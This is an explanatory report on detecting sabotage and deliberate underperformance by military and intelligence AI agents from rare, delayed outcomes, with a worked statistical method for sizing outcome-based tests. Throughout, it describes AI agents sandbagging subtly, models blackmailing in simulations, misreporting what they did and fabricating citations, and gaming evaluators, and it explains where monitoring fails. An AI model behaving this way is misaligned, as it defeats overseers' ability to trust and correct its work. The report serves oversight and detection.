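# Detecting sabotage by military AI when results are rare, unclear and late

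## What sabotage by a military AI agent would look like, and how results could reveal it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose an intelligence agency uses one to rank incoming reports by importance. Two hundred reports arrive each day, and the analysts have time to read only the top forty. On most days the ranking looks sensible. Occasionally the agent ranks a very important report sixtieth, but if an analyst asks why, there is a reasonable answer, such as that the source was new or that a similar warning last month came to nothing. A supervisor who checked the rankings one at a time would approve them all. To notice the problem, someone would have to wait a year, list the reports that turned out to matter, and check where the agent had ranked them. They would find that most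 were below the top forty.

That agent may be sabotaging its work, it may be bad at the job, or the year may have been unusual. Anyone who oversees AI agents in an armed force or an intelligence agency has to work out which, usually from few known results.

### The basic terms

Sabotage is when an AI agent deliberately harms the task its operators gave it. This includes deliberate underperformance (AI researchers also say "sandbagging"), where the agent knowingly does a task worse than it could. Deleting the reports outright would also be sabotage, but it would be much easier to catch.

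Overseers can look for sabotage in an agent's work or in its results. Action-level monitoring means inspecting individual outputs or steps for signs of wrongdoing. In the example, a person or a second AI system reads each ranking and the reasons for it. Outcome-based detection means inferring wrongdoing from how the work turned out. It is called aggregate statistical detection when the evidence is a pattern across many cases, none of which is suspicious alone. This is probably the only method that would work for the ranking agent.

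All outcome-based detection depends on scoring the work against ground truth, which is what was actually the case or what happened. For the ranking agent, ground truth is which reports really mattered. If that takes years to emerge, an overseer may use a proxy outcome, a result that is available soon and stands in for the real one. For example, a senior analyst could read all two hundred reports the same evening and pick forty, and the overseer could compare those with the agent's picks. This proxy is only as good as the analyst. A confounder is another cause, such as weather, enemy action or poor data, that changes outcomes and can be mistaken for sabotage or hide it. If the enemy spent that year feeding false reports through trusted sources, even an honest agent's rankings would have suffered.

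### Why accuracy checks do not settle the matter

Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that an agency could not avoid all this by checking the agent's output for errors. She sorts AI failures by the kind of problem each one poses. A model that invents an answer has an accuracy problem, one that fails a benchmark has a performance problem, and one with an exploitable software flaw has a cybersecurity problem. Once a system has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees, while its workings stay hard to inspect, the agency must also ask whether the system is doing the job the agency believes it is doing.

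An agent that selects and ranks reporting fits this description closely. Every sentence it passes on may be true, yet the analyst starts from a distorted picture because of what the agent left out or ranked low. Graves compares the agent's position to that of Kim Philby, who ran MI6's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section while spying for the Soviet Union. Philby stole secrets, but he also worked at the point where the service turned information into judgments. Routine monitoring also failed to catch Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades until the bureau obtained evidence from a Russian source.

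The argument works well against checks on single statements, but less well against scoring the selection itself, because comparing the rankings with what later mattered tests the choices that a fact-check misses. Even a good score would not establish trust, because it covers only the cases whose outcome somebody learned, and those may be the routine ones. Graves proposes that agencies ask whether an agent behaves differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, but doesn't say how many cases that comparison would take. The analogy with human spies also understates what an overseer can do, as Graves acknowledges, because an agency can pause an AI system, copy it and test it at scale.

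### Holding back, falling short, drifting or compromised

Even if the agent is at fault, it may not be underperforming deliberately. It may be incapable of better work, conditions may now differ from those it was trained in, or an adversary may have tampered with it. *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes misalignment from both unreliability and compromise by an adversary. It uses "misalignment" to mean that a system pursues objectives other than those intended.

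Misalignment in this sense is wider than sabotage. In one experiment that CNAS describes, a robotic arm in training to grasp objects learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The arm had no notion of deceiving anyone, whereas sabotage requires that the agent in some sense knows it is doing the work badly. It is hard to say what knowing amounts to in a language model, but one usable sign is that the model's written reasoning contradicts what it tells users. CNAS cites cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 did this.

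The contrast with inability is the most useful one for an overseer. If a system merely lacks capability, making it more capable improves its results. If it has learned the wrong objective, more capability may make things worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things will get better at finding them. CNAS adds that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one is more likely to take sustained action in the wrong direction, so its errors compound. An incapable ranking agent should therefore produce scattered misses that decrease after an upgrade, while a misaligned one should produce misses that lean in one direction and persist after the upgrade. I don't think an overseer should rely too heavily on this test, though, because a weak agent can also err in one direction, for instance if it learned mostly from English-language reports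 and undervalues those in Persian.

Drift, where results worsen because the world no longer resembles the agent's training, is harder to separate. CNAS has no category for it, though it does note that conflict is unusually likely to produce situations unlike any a system has met before. The same change can also expose a wrong objective that the agent had all along. In an example CNAS gives, an agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Until then, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced identical behaviour. So if a ranking agent's results worsen when a war breaks out, the timing is equally consistent with drift and with a flaw that peacetime never exposed.

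Compromise means that an adversary has altered or is steering the agent. The US Army worries about this with its own defensive agents: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", an official said in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026). CNAS concedes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one and that many of the same tools apply to both, but misalignment can emerge from training with no adversary involved. Results will rarely reveal which of the two occurred. Investigators would look for an intruder if the agent was compromised, but would have to suspect every other copy of the same model if it was misaligned.

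### What military and intelligence agents do in late 2026

The ranking agent is invented, but the CIA has announced something close to it. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and triage material and flag trends for human analysts, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also said that officers would manage teams of agents within a decade. All of the agency's analytic platforms should have such coworkers within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis's promise does not cover triage, the task in the opening example, because triage determines which material the analysts consider.

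The main American targeting system is Maven, software that combines battlefield data and helps staffs choose targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. A newer tool built on agents is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, covered a Washington hearing on whether people can check targets at that pace, a concern that had grown after the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Less time to check each proposal weakens action-level monitoring, so detecting sabotage depends more on results.

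The Army's cyber agents are further along than most. By August 2026 Army Cyber Command had 17 teams, which it called agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements, searching the defence network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command trains its agents, runs them in an isolated test environment and then lets them into the Army's part of the network, where humans check their work. Its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, spoke in October of reducing the guardrails step by step, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). An offensive programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is at an early stage. Documents obtained by Biddle for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) describe agents that would find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize"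 targets there. In April, fully autonomous deployment was "off the table" for the wider US Cyber Command, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

Pentagon policy favours speed. In the AI strategy it issued in January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, tells its leaders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The department thus treats imperfect alignment as a real but lesser risk, though CNAS points out that the strategy never defines alignment. Under the same strategy, the department is also starting a project to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If models change every few months, each will have only a short record of results in which to detect sabotage.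 On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on guidance for setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier.

### How much evidence there is for concern

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that, in simulated workplaces, leading models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts against the organisation they worked for. It called this behaviour "agentic misalignment". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

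Both findings concern AI systems that took unauthorised actions, whereas the agent in the ranking example quietly does its assigned work badly. The GPT-5 findings in the CNAS paper are closer to that example. In conversations representative of ordinary use, the model sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done. CNAS also says that misaligned behaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment. Graves notes that a later Anthropic model had a blackmail rate near zero, though models' growing awareness of being tested makes such improvements harder to interpret.

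No deliberate sabotage by a deployed military AI agent appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. Eubank said in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents "have strayed to this point". That is some reassurance that agents are staying within their permitted bounds, since human checks of each task are good at catching those that leave them. It is much less reassuring about agents that stay within their bounds and do poor work. The lack of public cases is also weak evidence that no sabotage has occurred, partly because so much of the work is secret and partly because sabotage of this kind would look like ordinary failure to the people nearest to it.

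### From a bad result to a finding of sabotage

An overseer who sees that the important reports ended up low needs four successive inferences to conclude that the agent put them there on purpose, and any of the four can fail.

Results can reveal sabotage only if somebody learns them, and often nobody does. If a report warns of an attack and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the other side may have changed its plans. Other results arrive very late. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which analyses early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians, but it was published only in November 2026, years after the events.

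Detecting sabotage then requires many known outcomes. One important report ranked sixtieth is not evidence of sabotage. If twenty of the twenty-five reports that mattered that year were ranked too low to be read, chance is a poor explanation, provided that an honest agent would seldom have ranked them so low. Statistical tests can determine how many cases are enough, and the number depends heavily on how well the agent would do if it were trying.

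Even a pattern too strong to be chance may have an innocent cause. Graves recalls that before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them, because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. If someone had later scored how the analysts handled those reports, the record would have looked like a saboteur's, because they had set aside important warnings for reasons that seemed sound, even though they did so in good faith. An AI agent can also pick up a mistaken assumption, from its training data or from the analysts whose past rankings it learned to imitate.

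Results do not directly show intent. Even if the overseer has ruled out the enemy, the data and inherited assumptions as causes of a shortfall, the agent may have been unable to do better. The case for sabotage is stronger if the same agent handles equally difficult reports well when less depends on them, or if its written reasoning shows that it recognised a report as important before ranking it low. Without such evidence, the overseer can show that the agent did the job badly, and can reasonably take it off the job, but cannot say that it did so deliberately.

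## Finding out which results ever become known, and how late

Before an overseer can look for a pattern in an agent's results, someone has to list the results that will exist. For each kind of task the agent does, the list includes what would count as ground truth, how often anyone finds it out, who finds it out, and when. The resolved share is the fraction of the agent's cases whose outcome ever becomes known well enough to score. The resolution lag is the time between a piece of work and when it can be scored. If an agent handles 1,000 cases and analysts learn the outcomes of 50 of them two years later, the resolved share is 5 percent, the lag is two years, and statistical tests can use at most those 50 outcomes.

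### An inventory by task

Military tasks differ widely in how often their results become known and how late. The frequencies and delays below are rough estimates, except for the share of strike targets, which auditors counted after the 1991 Gulf War. A real unit would replace these figures with its own counts.

| Task | Ground truth | How often it becomes known | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
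| Maintenance | The part failed, or a workshop found it worn or sound | Most cases; thousands a year in a large fleet | Mechanics and workshops | Days to months |
| Logistics | The right supplies arrived in time | Nearly every delivery | The receiving unit | Days to weeks |
| Cyber defence | An intruder was, or was not, in the network | Most alerts that people investigate, few that they dismiss | Network defenders | Hours if investigated; otherwise months or never |
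| Cyber attack | The adversary lost the use of the system | Some operations | Operators, then intelligence analysts | Minutes for access, weeks or more for the effect |
| Strike targeting | The target was what the agent took it for, and the strike had the intended effect | About half of the numbered strategic targets in 1991 | Damage analysts; investigators who reach the site | Days to years |
| Warning of attack | The adversary had decided to attack | A few cases a year at most | The adversary; the defender, if the attack comes | Days if it comes; otherwise decades or never |
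| Strategic forecasts | The development happened by the stated date | A few a year | Analysts who go back and check | Years |

Results in maintenance and logistics usually become known quickly because people need them for their own work. Suppose an agent predicts that a helicopter gearbox will fail within 50 flying hours. If the mechanics leave it in, they find out whether it fails. If they replace it, a workshop can open it and look for wear. Either way, somebody records the result on a form, and an overseer who collects the forms could notice a fall in accuracy within weeks. There are exceptions. For example, if an agent sets ammunition stocks for a major war, nobody finds out whether they were adequate until such a war happens.

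In cyber defence, when one of Army Cyber Command's hunting agents flags a computer, a person can examine it the same day. If the agent passes the computer as clean, usually nobody examines it, and the defenders learn of a mistake only if an intruder later does something visible. In a cyber attack on an air defence network, the operators see at once whether they got in, but they may need weeks of other intelligence to learn whether the adversary's crews lost their radar picture or switched to a backup.

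Warnings of war are much harder to check, because the ground truth is a decision that another government makes in secret and can reverse. An agent that watches one adversary for signs of war may never see a true case while in service. Smaller events such as missile tests are more frequent and could serve as proxy outcomes, but skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting an invasion. Many strategic forecasts are also too vague to score. No outcome would refute the judgment that a regime's position "is likely to weaken", so researchers who study forecast accuracy insist on dates and definitions.

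Much of the work of the CIA's planned AI coworkers, which are supposed to help draft key judgments, would fall in the bottom two rows, so results are scarcest for some of the agents whose errors would matter most. An agency might run the same model in a supply depot and on a warning desk. Even thousands of good results from the depot would be weak evidence about how the model behaves on the warning desk.

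### What auditors could score after the Gulf War

Strike targeting falls in the middle of the table, and one campaign has a detailed account of how much could be scored. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for the US Congress, spent three and a half years studying the 43-day air war against Iraq in 1991. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), combines records of strikes on 862 numbered targets with battle damage assessments, the military's estimates of what an attack did to its target. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had written these assessments during the war. GAO used the fullest kind, which pooled all available intelligence and judged whether the target still functioned.

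The DIA had written such reports on 432 targets. The auditors could match 357 of these with strike data, or 41 percent of the 862 targets. They rated the campaign fully successful against 190 and not fully successful against 167. The second group included targets on which the DIA had too little information to confirm success, so the share with a clear result was at most 41 percent. An overseer who copies this method should record failures and unknowns separately. Otherwise, the agent will seem to perform worse when clouds hide the targets.

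The 357 were not a fair sample either. The DIA assessed the targets that US Central Command asked about, some of them more than ten times, and GAO called their representativeness "unknowable". After the war, nobody updated or checked the great majority of the assessments. Some images were taken from a poor angle, and some reconnaissance flights may have photographed a target before a delayed strike reached it. The DIA also believed that its analysts had improved as the war went on, so their improvement could have caused a change in the scores over those six weeks.

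Even a sound assessment seldom showed which weapon had done the damage, because several aircraft often bombed the same aimpoint before anyone looked at it. GAO counted the assessed targets that each type of aircraft or missile had helped to attack. The counts add up to 718 for 357 targets, so on average two types had attacked each target. The F-111F bomber took part in 3.2 fully successful outcomes for every one that was not fully successful, and the B-52 in 0.7, but the auditors could not say that the F-111F had caused the successes.

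Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, attacked the study on this point. He complained that the auditors gave equal weight to every strike between two assessments, whether it came early against strong defences or late against weak ones, according to *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial about an earlier summary of the findings. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it was not neutral, but the complaint is fair, and the auditors admitted that they could not separate one system's effects from another's. The same gap in the data also undermines the Air Force's claims for its own aircraft. An overseer will face this problem whenever an AI agent is one of several contributors to a target file, because a bad strike then counts equally against the agent, the other software and the staff.

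For the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs, investigators could at least trace individual bombs. After the war the Pentagon told Congress that 80 percent of them had hit. The F-117 wing's own analysts had scored the bombs from cockpit video. GAO found 1,677 reported hits in the wing's database, of which 535, or 32 percent, either had no supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video record at all. One credited hit was recorded with the remark that the bomb had struck the wrong bunker, and some credited hits had missed by as much as 540 feet. During the war, the wing's officials counted a hit if they thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, whereas in peacetime training the wing had counted any bomb without video as a miss and treated a distance of more than three feet as a gross error.

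The auditors concluded that the true hit rate was between 55 and 80 percent. They also found that a quarter of the planned F-117 strikes had dropped no bomb, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the hit rate by the 75 percent of planned strikes that did drop a bomb gives a planned strike a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target. The covering letter compares this lower range with the original 80 percent as if both were hit rates, although the 80 percent is a share of bombs dropped and the lower range is a share of strikes planned. The corrections appeared in a classified report in July 1996 and became public in June 1997, more than six years after the war.

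The difference between 80 and 55 percent here comes entirely from deciding which reported hits to believe, with no change in the bombing. A fall that large would alarm anyone watching an AI agent for sabotage. An overseer therefore has to fix the scoring rule before the results come in, use the same rule in training and in war, and have someone other than the unit or agent being assessed do the scoring.

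Who gets the result also matters. At least seven guided bombs hit one bunker at Tallil airfield, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. The DIA blamed the extra strikes on information that planners did not have, use or properly understand. The inventory should list both who first sees each outcome and who needs it.

### Why the known outcomes mislead

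Even if an overseer collects every outcome that ever becomes known, those outcomes are not a random sample of the agent's work. This bias can make a bad agent look good or an honest one look bad.

Outcomes are recorded mainly where somebody acted or looked, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Gulf War planners listed 21 Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical sites, and wartime assessments found 16 of them successfully destroyed. After the war, UN inspectors searched more than 60 locations for chemical weapons alone, and GAO acknowledged that US intelligence had not identified all of the facilities. Damage reports could not have revealed the missing sites, because they cover only targets that were bombed.

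The ranking agent from the opening example has the same problem. In a 30-day month it ranks 6,000 reports, and the analysts read the top 1,200. Suppose 30 of those turn out to matter. If nobody opens the other 4,800, the agent appears to have missed nothing. If the overseer has analysts read 200 of the unread reports, chosen at random, and they find two that matter, the best estimate is that 1 percent of the unread reports mattered, or 48 in all. The agent would then have put only 30 of 78 important reports where analysts would see them. Because this estimate rests on only two reports, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 170. The random sample also takes five days of the analysts' reading time, but without something like it the unread reports will contribute almost nothing to the agent's score.

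A warning can also prevent the event it predicted. If an agent warns that a militia will ambush a convoy on Thursday, and the commander changes the route and nothing happens, the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose an agent gives 20 such warnings. Commanders act on 12 of them, and three attacks follow anyway. They ignore the other eight, and six attacks follow. By a simple count, the agent was right nine times out of 20, or 45 percent. But the precautions may have prevented as many as nine attacks, which would raise its accuracy to 90 percent. Scoring only the ignored warnings gives 75 percent, but that sample may be biased, because commanders presumably ignored those warnings for a reason. It is safer to treat a heeded warning as unresolved unless intercepts, prisoners or captured plans later show what the other side intended. This further lowers the share of warnings that are resolved,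 but it keeps an honest agent from accumulating false alarms because people trust it.

Cases that resolve quickly differ from those that resolve slowly. Suppose that in January an agent gives each of 100 events a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of the year, and it is exactly right: 20 of them happen, spread evenly over the months. At the end of June about ten forecasts have resolved, all for events that happened, because a forecast can't resolve as "did not happen" until the deadline passes. Anyone who scored the agent on these in June would conclude that it had badly underestimated the risks. To avoid this, the overseer should group cases by the date of the work and wait until every case in a group has reached its deadline before scoring it.

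Cases with quick results may also be the easier ones. GAO found clear success against Iraqi oil and electrical targets, but success against mobile Scud missiles and the Republican Guard was among the hardest to measure. An agent's good score on power stations is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on missile launchers. First estimates may also be too high. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent of the Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit their intended targets. A later study by the DIA and the Center for Naval Analyses found that, among the missiles whose effects could be assessed, about as many had failed to arrive as had hit.

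### How long Ames and Hanssen went undetected

Intelligence agencies have had to work with late results before, when searching for spies in their own ranks. In the best-documented American cases, those of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, the agencies noticed terrible results long before they knew the cause.

Ames approached the Soviet embassy in April 1985. On June 13 he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). Between September 1985 and January 1986 the CIA learned that the Soviets had arrested three of its most valuable agents, and by the autumn of 1986 it knew that as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations were lost or in trouble. Yet the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994, almost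 nine years after he approached the embassy. The resolution lag for the losses was a matter of months, and the rest of the delay came from working out what had caused them.

The losses had several other possible explanations. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983, had also sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Of the 16 lost agents counted in July 1988, Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six. Investigators also suspected Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, of letting the KGB into the building, and spent months on that theory before dropping it in August 1987. The KGB planted false explanations too, including a 1988 story that blamed five of the losses on carelessness by the agents or their CIA handlers.

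Two mistakes in the CIA's analysis are especially relevant to AI. Early on, a senior official reviewed the lost cases one by one and found a problem in each that could explain its loss. The theory that every case held "the seeds of its own destruction" persisted for years, even though so many losses in so short a time made coincidence a poor explanation. Someone who reviews an AI agent's bad results one at a time is likely to reach the same reassuring conclusion. The task force that followed looked for patterns among the lost cases but, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence notes, never fully analyzed the cases that had survived. Without that comparison, it could not tell which features were unique to the lost cases.

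A match between two sets of records finally pointed to Ames. About 40 CIA employees had access to all of the lost cases, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997). Ames, one of them, had met a Soviet diplomat several times in 1985 and 1986 and had made large cash deposits on the next business day. Both sets of records existed by 1988, but investigators did not ask for them until the summer of 1992.

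Hanssen lasted much longer. He began spying in November 1979, stopped and restarted twice, and was still passing documents when the FBI arrested him in February 2001, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). The FBI first saw losses attributable to Hanssen in late 1986, when it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two best sources in the KGB. But Ames had named the same two men a few months before Hanssen did, so Ames's betrayal alone could explain the arrests. In 1988 an FBI study of more than 50 compromised operations suggested that the spy was more likely to be in the CIA, although Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant operations. The bureau later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, and during that search it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of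 its own employees.

Analysis of the losses never led to Hanssen, and the Russian source's evidence reached the FBI only in late 2000. The FBI's own records could have helped much earlier, because Hanssen had repeatedly searched the bureau's case database for his name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could log such searches, but nobody reviewed the logs unless there was already an allegation. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone to investigate. The FBI often could not determine who had seen which paper files.

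A sabotaging AI agent would in some ways be harder to detect than Ames or Hanssen. Ames's betrayals led to arrests and executions, and the KGB acted on them unusually quickly. An agent that ranks important reports too low causes nothing as noticeable. Money and a foreign informant exposed the two men, but an AI agent has no bank account and, unless an adversary has tampered with it, no foreign handler who could give it away. Neither man had to do his official job badly in order to spy. Both had mediocre stretches, but Hanssen's evaluations were generally average to favourable. The cases are therefore evidence of how long it takes to trace a cause, not of how visible deliberate underperformance would be.

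In other ways, investigating an AI agent should be easier. Its overseer usually knows which system did the work and doesn't have to start with 40 suspects. Investigators can also rerun a copy of the agent on the same task, which they could not do with Ames, but only if somebody has kept one. New models arrive every few months, so an agent might be several generations out of date before anyone doubts its work.

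### What to keep until the truth arrives

Graves imagines officials discovering that an agent distorted a stream of analysis six months earlier, and notes that they would need to know which judgments to reopen. Whether they can find out depends on what the agency stored when the agent did the work. The F-117 auditors could not settle on a single hit rate, partly because the wing had lost or mislabelled some of its videotapes and recorded over others during the war.

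The log needs to record everything the agent saw at the time, including its instructions and the documents it retrieved, along with its written reasoning and its output before anyone edited it. Without the original inputs, reviewers will judge the agent by what they have since learned. The log also has to include what the agent rejected. For the ranking agent, that means the order of all 200 reports each day, since a record of the top 40 would omit the reports the overseer will later want to find. The agent should not be able to alter the log.

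A product name is not enough to identify a system, because the supplier can change the model behind it and a unit can change the instructions, the search tools or the documents the agent draws on. The agency should therefore record the exact model version, store the whole configuration and secure the right to run the model after the supplier retires it. Language models usually vary from one run to the next, so a single bad ranking may have been a fluke. If investigators can restore the old version and repeat the task 100 times, they can see whether it ranks the crucial report sixtieth in three runs or in 90. This shows whether the low ranking is a stable tendency, but not why it happens.

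An agent's work can also spread into other products. An analyst may take a sentence from an agent's draft, a second analyst may copy it into an estimate, and a planner may rely on that estimate a year later. Graves proposes that agencies track which products each agent influences, so that a damage assessment can cover the judgments as well as the software. This record also helps with attribution if it shows who else contributed and what people changed. If a draft proves wrong after an analyst rewrote half of it, the overseer can check whether the error was in the agent's half.

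Each entry should also have a place for the outcome, which someone fills in later under a rule the unit wrote in advance. The entry should name the person who will check and the date, and note whether anyone acted on the judgment, because acting on a warning can change the outcome. The date should be fixed because records are of little use if nobody reads them, as the FBI's search logs and Ames's bank deposits showed. The agency has to keep these records for longer than the longest lag in its inventory, which is many years for strategic forecasts.

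Such an archive would be a valuable target for spies because it would gather in one place secrets that an agency normally keeps apart. Most of what Hanssen passed to Moscow from 1999 onwards came from improper searches of a central database. This risk is a reason to restrict access to the archive and review who searches it. It may also justify keeping the most sensitive inputs in their original systems and storing in the log only a reference and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. An agency that keeps no archive avoids the risk but gives up most of what it could learn from late results.

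### A unit with 600 judgments a year

In a hypothetical unit, an agent drafts 600 intelligence judgments a year, or 50 a month. The resolved share is 40 percent, so 240 of a year's judgments eventually receive a score and 360 never do. That share is close to what the Gulf War auditors achieved with fixed targets, and it would be optimistic for a warning desk. For simplicity, the example assumes that every known outcome arrives exactly 12 months after the draft.

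Suppose that the agent starts work in January 2027 and begins to underperform deliberately on July 1. The unit receives no scores in 2027. In the first half of 2028 it receives 120, which look fine because they all come from work done before July 2027. The first affected outcome arrives in July 2028. By the end of that year the unit has 120 affected outcomes, and whether that is enough to detect the sabotage depends on how far the success rate has fallen and on what it should have been. By then the agent has drafted 900 judgments since it began to underperform. If the unit replaces its model every six months, it can score only about 120 outcomes for each version, and the first arrives six months after that version is retired.

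## Calculating how many known results a detection needs

At the end of 2028, the hypothetical unit has 120 scored judgments from the period in which its agent was underperforming. Four numbers determine whether that is enough. The baseline is the agent's expected success rate when it does its best, here 80 percent. The drop is how far the agent's actual success rate falls below the baseline. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the agent is honest, and power is the chance of an alarm when the drop is real. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, and the unit does the same. An armed force might want stricter values, since a test with 80 percent power misses one real case in five.

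### From luck to a formula

Suppose the unit has only 29 scored judgments. An honest agent that is right 80 percent of the time will make about six errors in 29 cases, but it will sometimes make eight or nine through bad luck. It will make ten or more in only 4.9 percent of such samples, so the unit can set its alarm at ten errors. If the agent's success rate has fallen to 60 percent, it will reach ten errors 79 percent of the time. The unit will probably miss a fall to 75 percent, because the agent will then reach ten errors only 17 percent of the time.

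For larger samples there is a standard approximation. Write p₀ for the baseline and p₁ for the lower success rate that the overseer wants to detect. The number of scored cases needed is

n = ( (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁) )²

The square roots measure how much a single result varies by luck. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80 percent power. For a fall from 80 to 75 percent, the top line is 1.645 × 0.4 plus 0.842 × 0.433, or about 1.022. Dividing by 0.05 gives 20.4, and squaring that gives about 418 cases. A fall to 60 percent needs about 29 cases, a fall to 70 percent about 109, and a fall to 78 percent more than 2,500. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases, so small drops quickly become impractical to detect.

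Stricter standards also require more cases. For the five-point drop, cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent raises the number needed from 418 to 671, and increasing power to 95 percent instead raises it to 751. A higher baseline lowers the number because a reliable agent's results vary less. Detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent takes only about 150 cases.

The formula assumes that the overseer looks only for a fall, tests once, and has cases whose outcomes are independent. Intelligence judgments often aren't independent, because one bad source can spoil several of them. If judgments come in batches of five and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the unit needs 1.8 times as many cases, or about 750 for the five-point drop.

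The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows the baseline exactly. Suppose the unit tests 418 cases against a baseline of 80 percent, but this year's cases are slightly harder and an honest agent would get only 78 percent right. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 26 percent. If the unit has to estimate the baseline from a sample, the estimate will also vary by chance. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent then takes about 860 baseline cases and 860 new ones. The obvious source for the baseline cases is the agent's own early record, but if the agent has underperformed since its first day, the comparison will show no drop.

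### From cases to months

The unit scores 240 judgments for each year of work, or 20 a month, so the agent needs about 21 months to produce 418 cases that will be scored. The last score arrives 12 months later. If the agent's success rate fell to 75 percent on July 1, 2027, the unit could test for the drop in late March 2030, after the agent had drafted about 1,650 more judgments. If the rate fell to 60 percent instead, the agent would need only six weeks to produce the required 29 cases, and the unit could run the test in mid-August 2028.

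Nearly all of the delay in detecting the large drop is the resolution lag, while most of the delay for the small drop is the time needed to collect cases. Collecting cases faster would therefore help mainly with the small drop. If the unit found a way to score 80 percent of its judgments instead of 40, it would detect the small drop more than ten months sooner, but the large one only about three weeks sooner. Ten units running the same agent on comparable work could pool their results and produce 418 cases in about two months, though they would still have to wait a year for the last outcomes.

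### When the model changes first

These calculations assume that the agent stays the same. The Pentagon's AI strategy makes its 30-day target for adopting new models "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition" (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). It also calls for monthly reports on how fast the department's flagship AI projects deploy their systems (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has said the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (quoted in Al Majalla, *From development to doctrine*). The 30-day target doesn't limit how long an older model may stay in use, but a unit that followed Hegseth's remark closely would replace its models more than once a year.

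The table gives the smallest drop from an 80 percent baseline that the unit could detect with 80 percent power using only one version's cases.

| Time in service | Cases eventually scored | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | about 24 points |
| 3 months | 60 | about 14 points |
| 6 months | 120 | about 9.5 points |
| 12 months | 240 | about 6.6 points |
| 21 months | 418 | 5 points |

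So 120 cases are enough to detect a drop of roughly 9.5 points or more. A version that was in use for six months and underperformed by five points would usually go undetected, even after every available outcome had arrived.

Pooling cases from successive versions can raise or lower the chance of an alarm. If two six-month versions both underperform by 6.6 points, testing each one separately gives a 56 percent chance of an alarm, and pooling them raises it to 80 percent. But if only one of them underperforms, by 9.5 points, pooling lowers the chance from 80 percent to about 57 percent, because the honest version's results mask the other's. Pooling therefore makes sense when the overseer suspects a cause the versions share, such as training data, instructions or a common parent model, but much less sense when the suspected fault arrived with one update.

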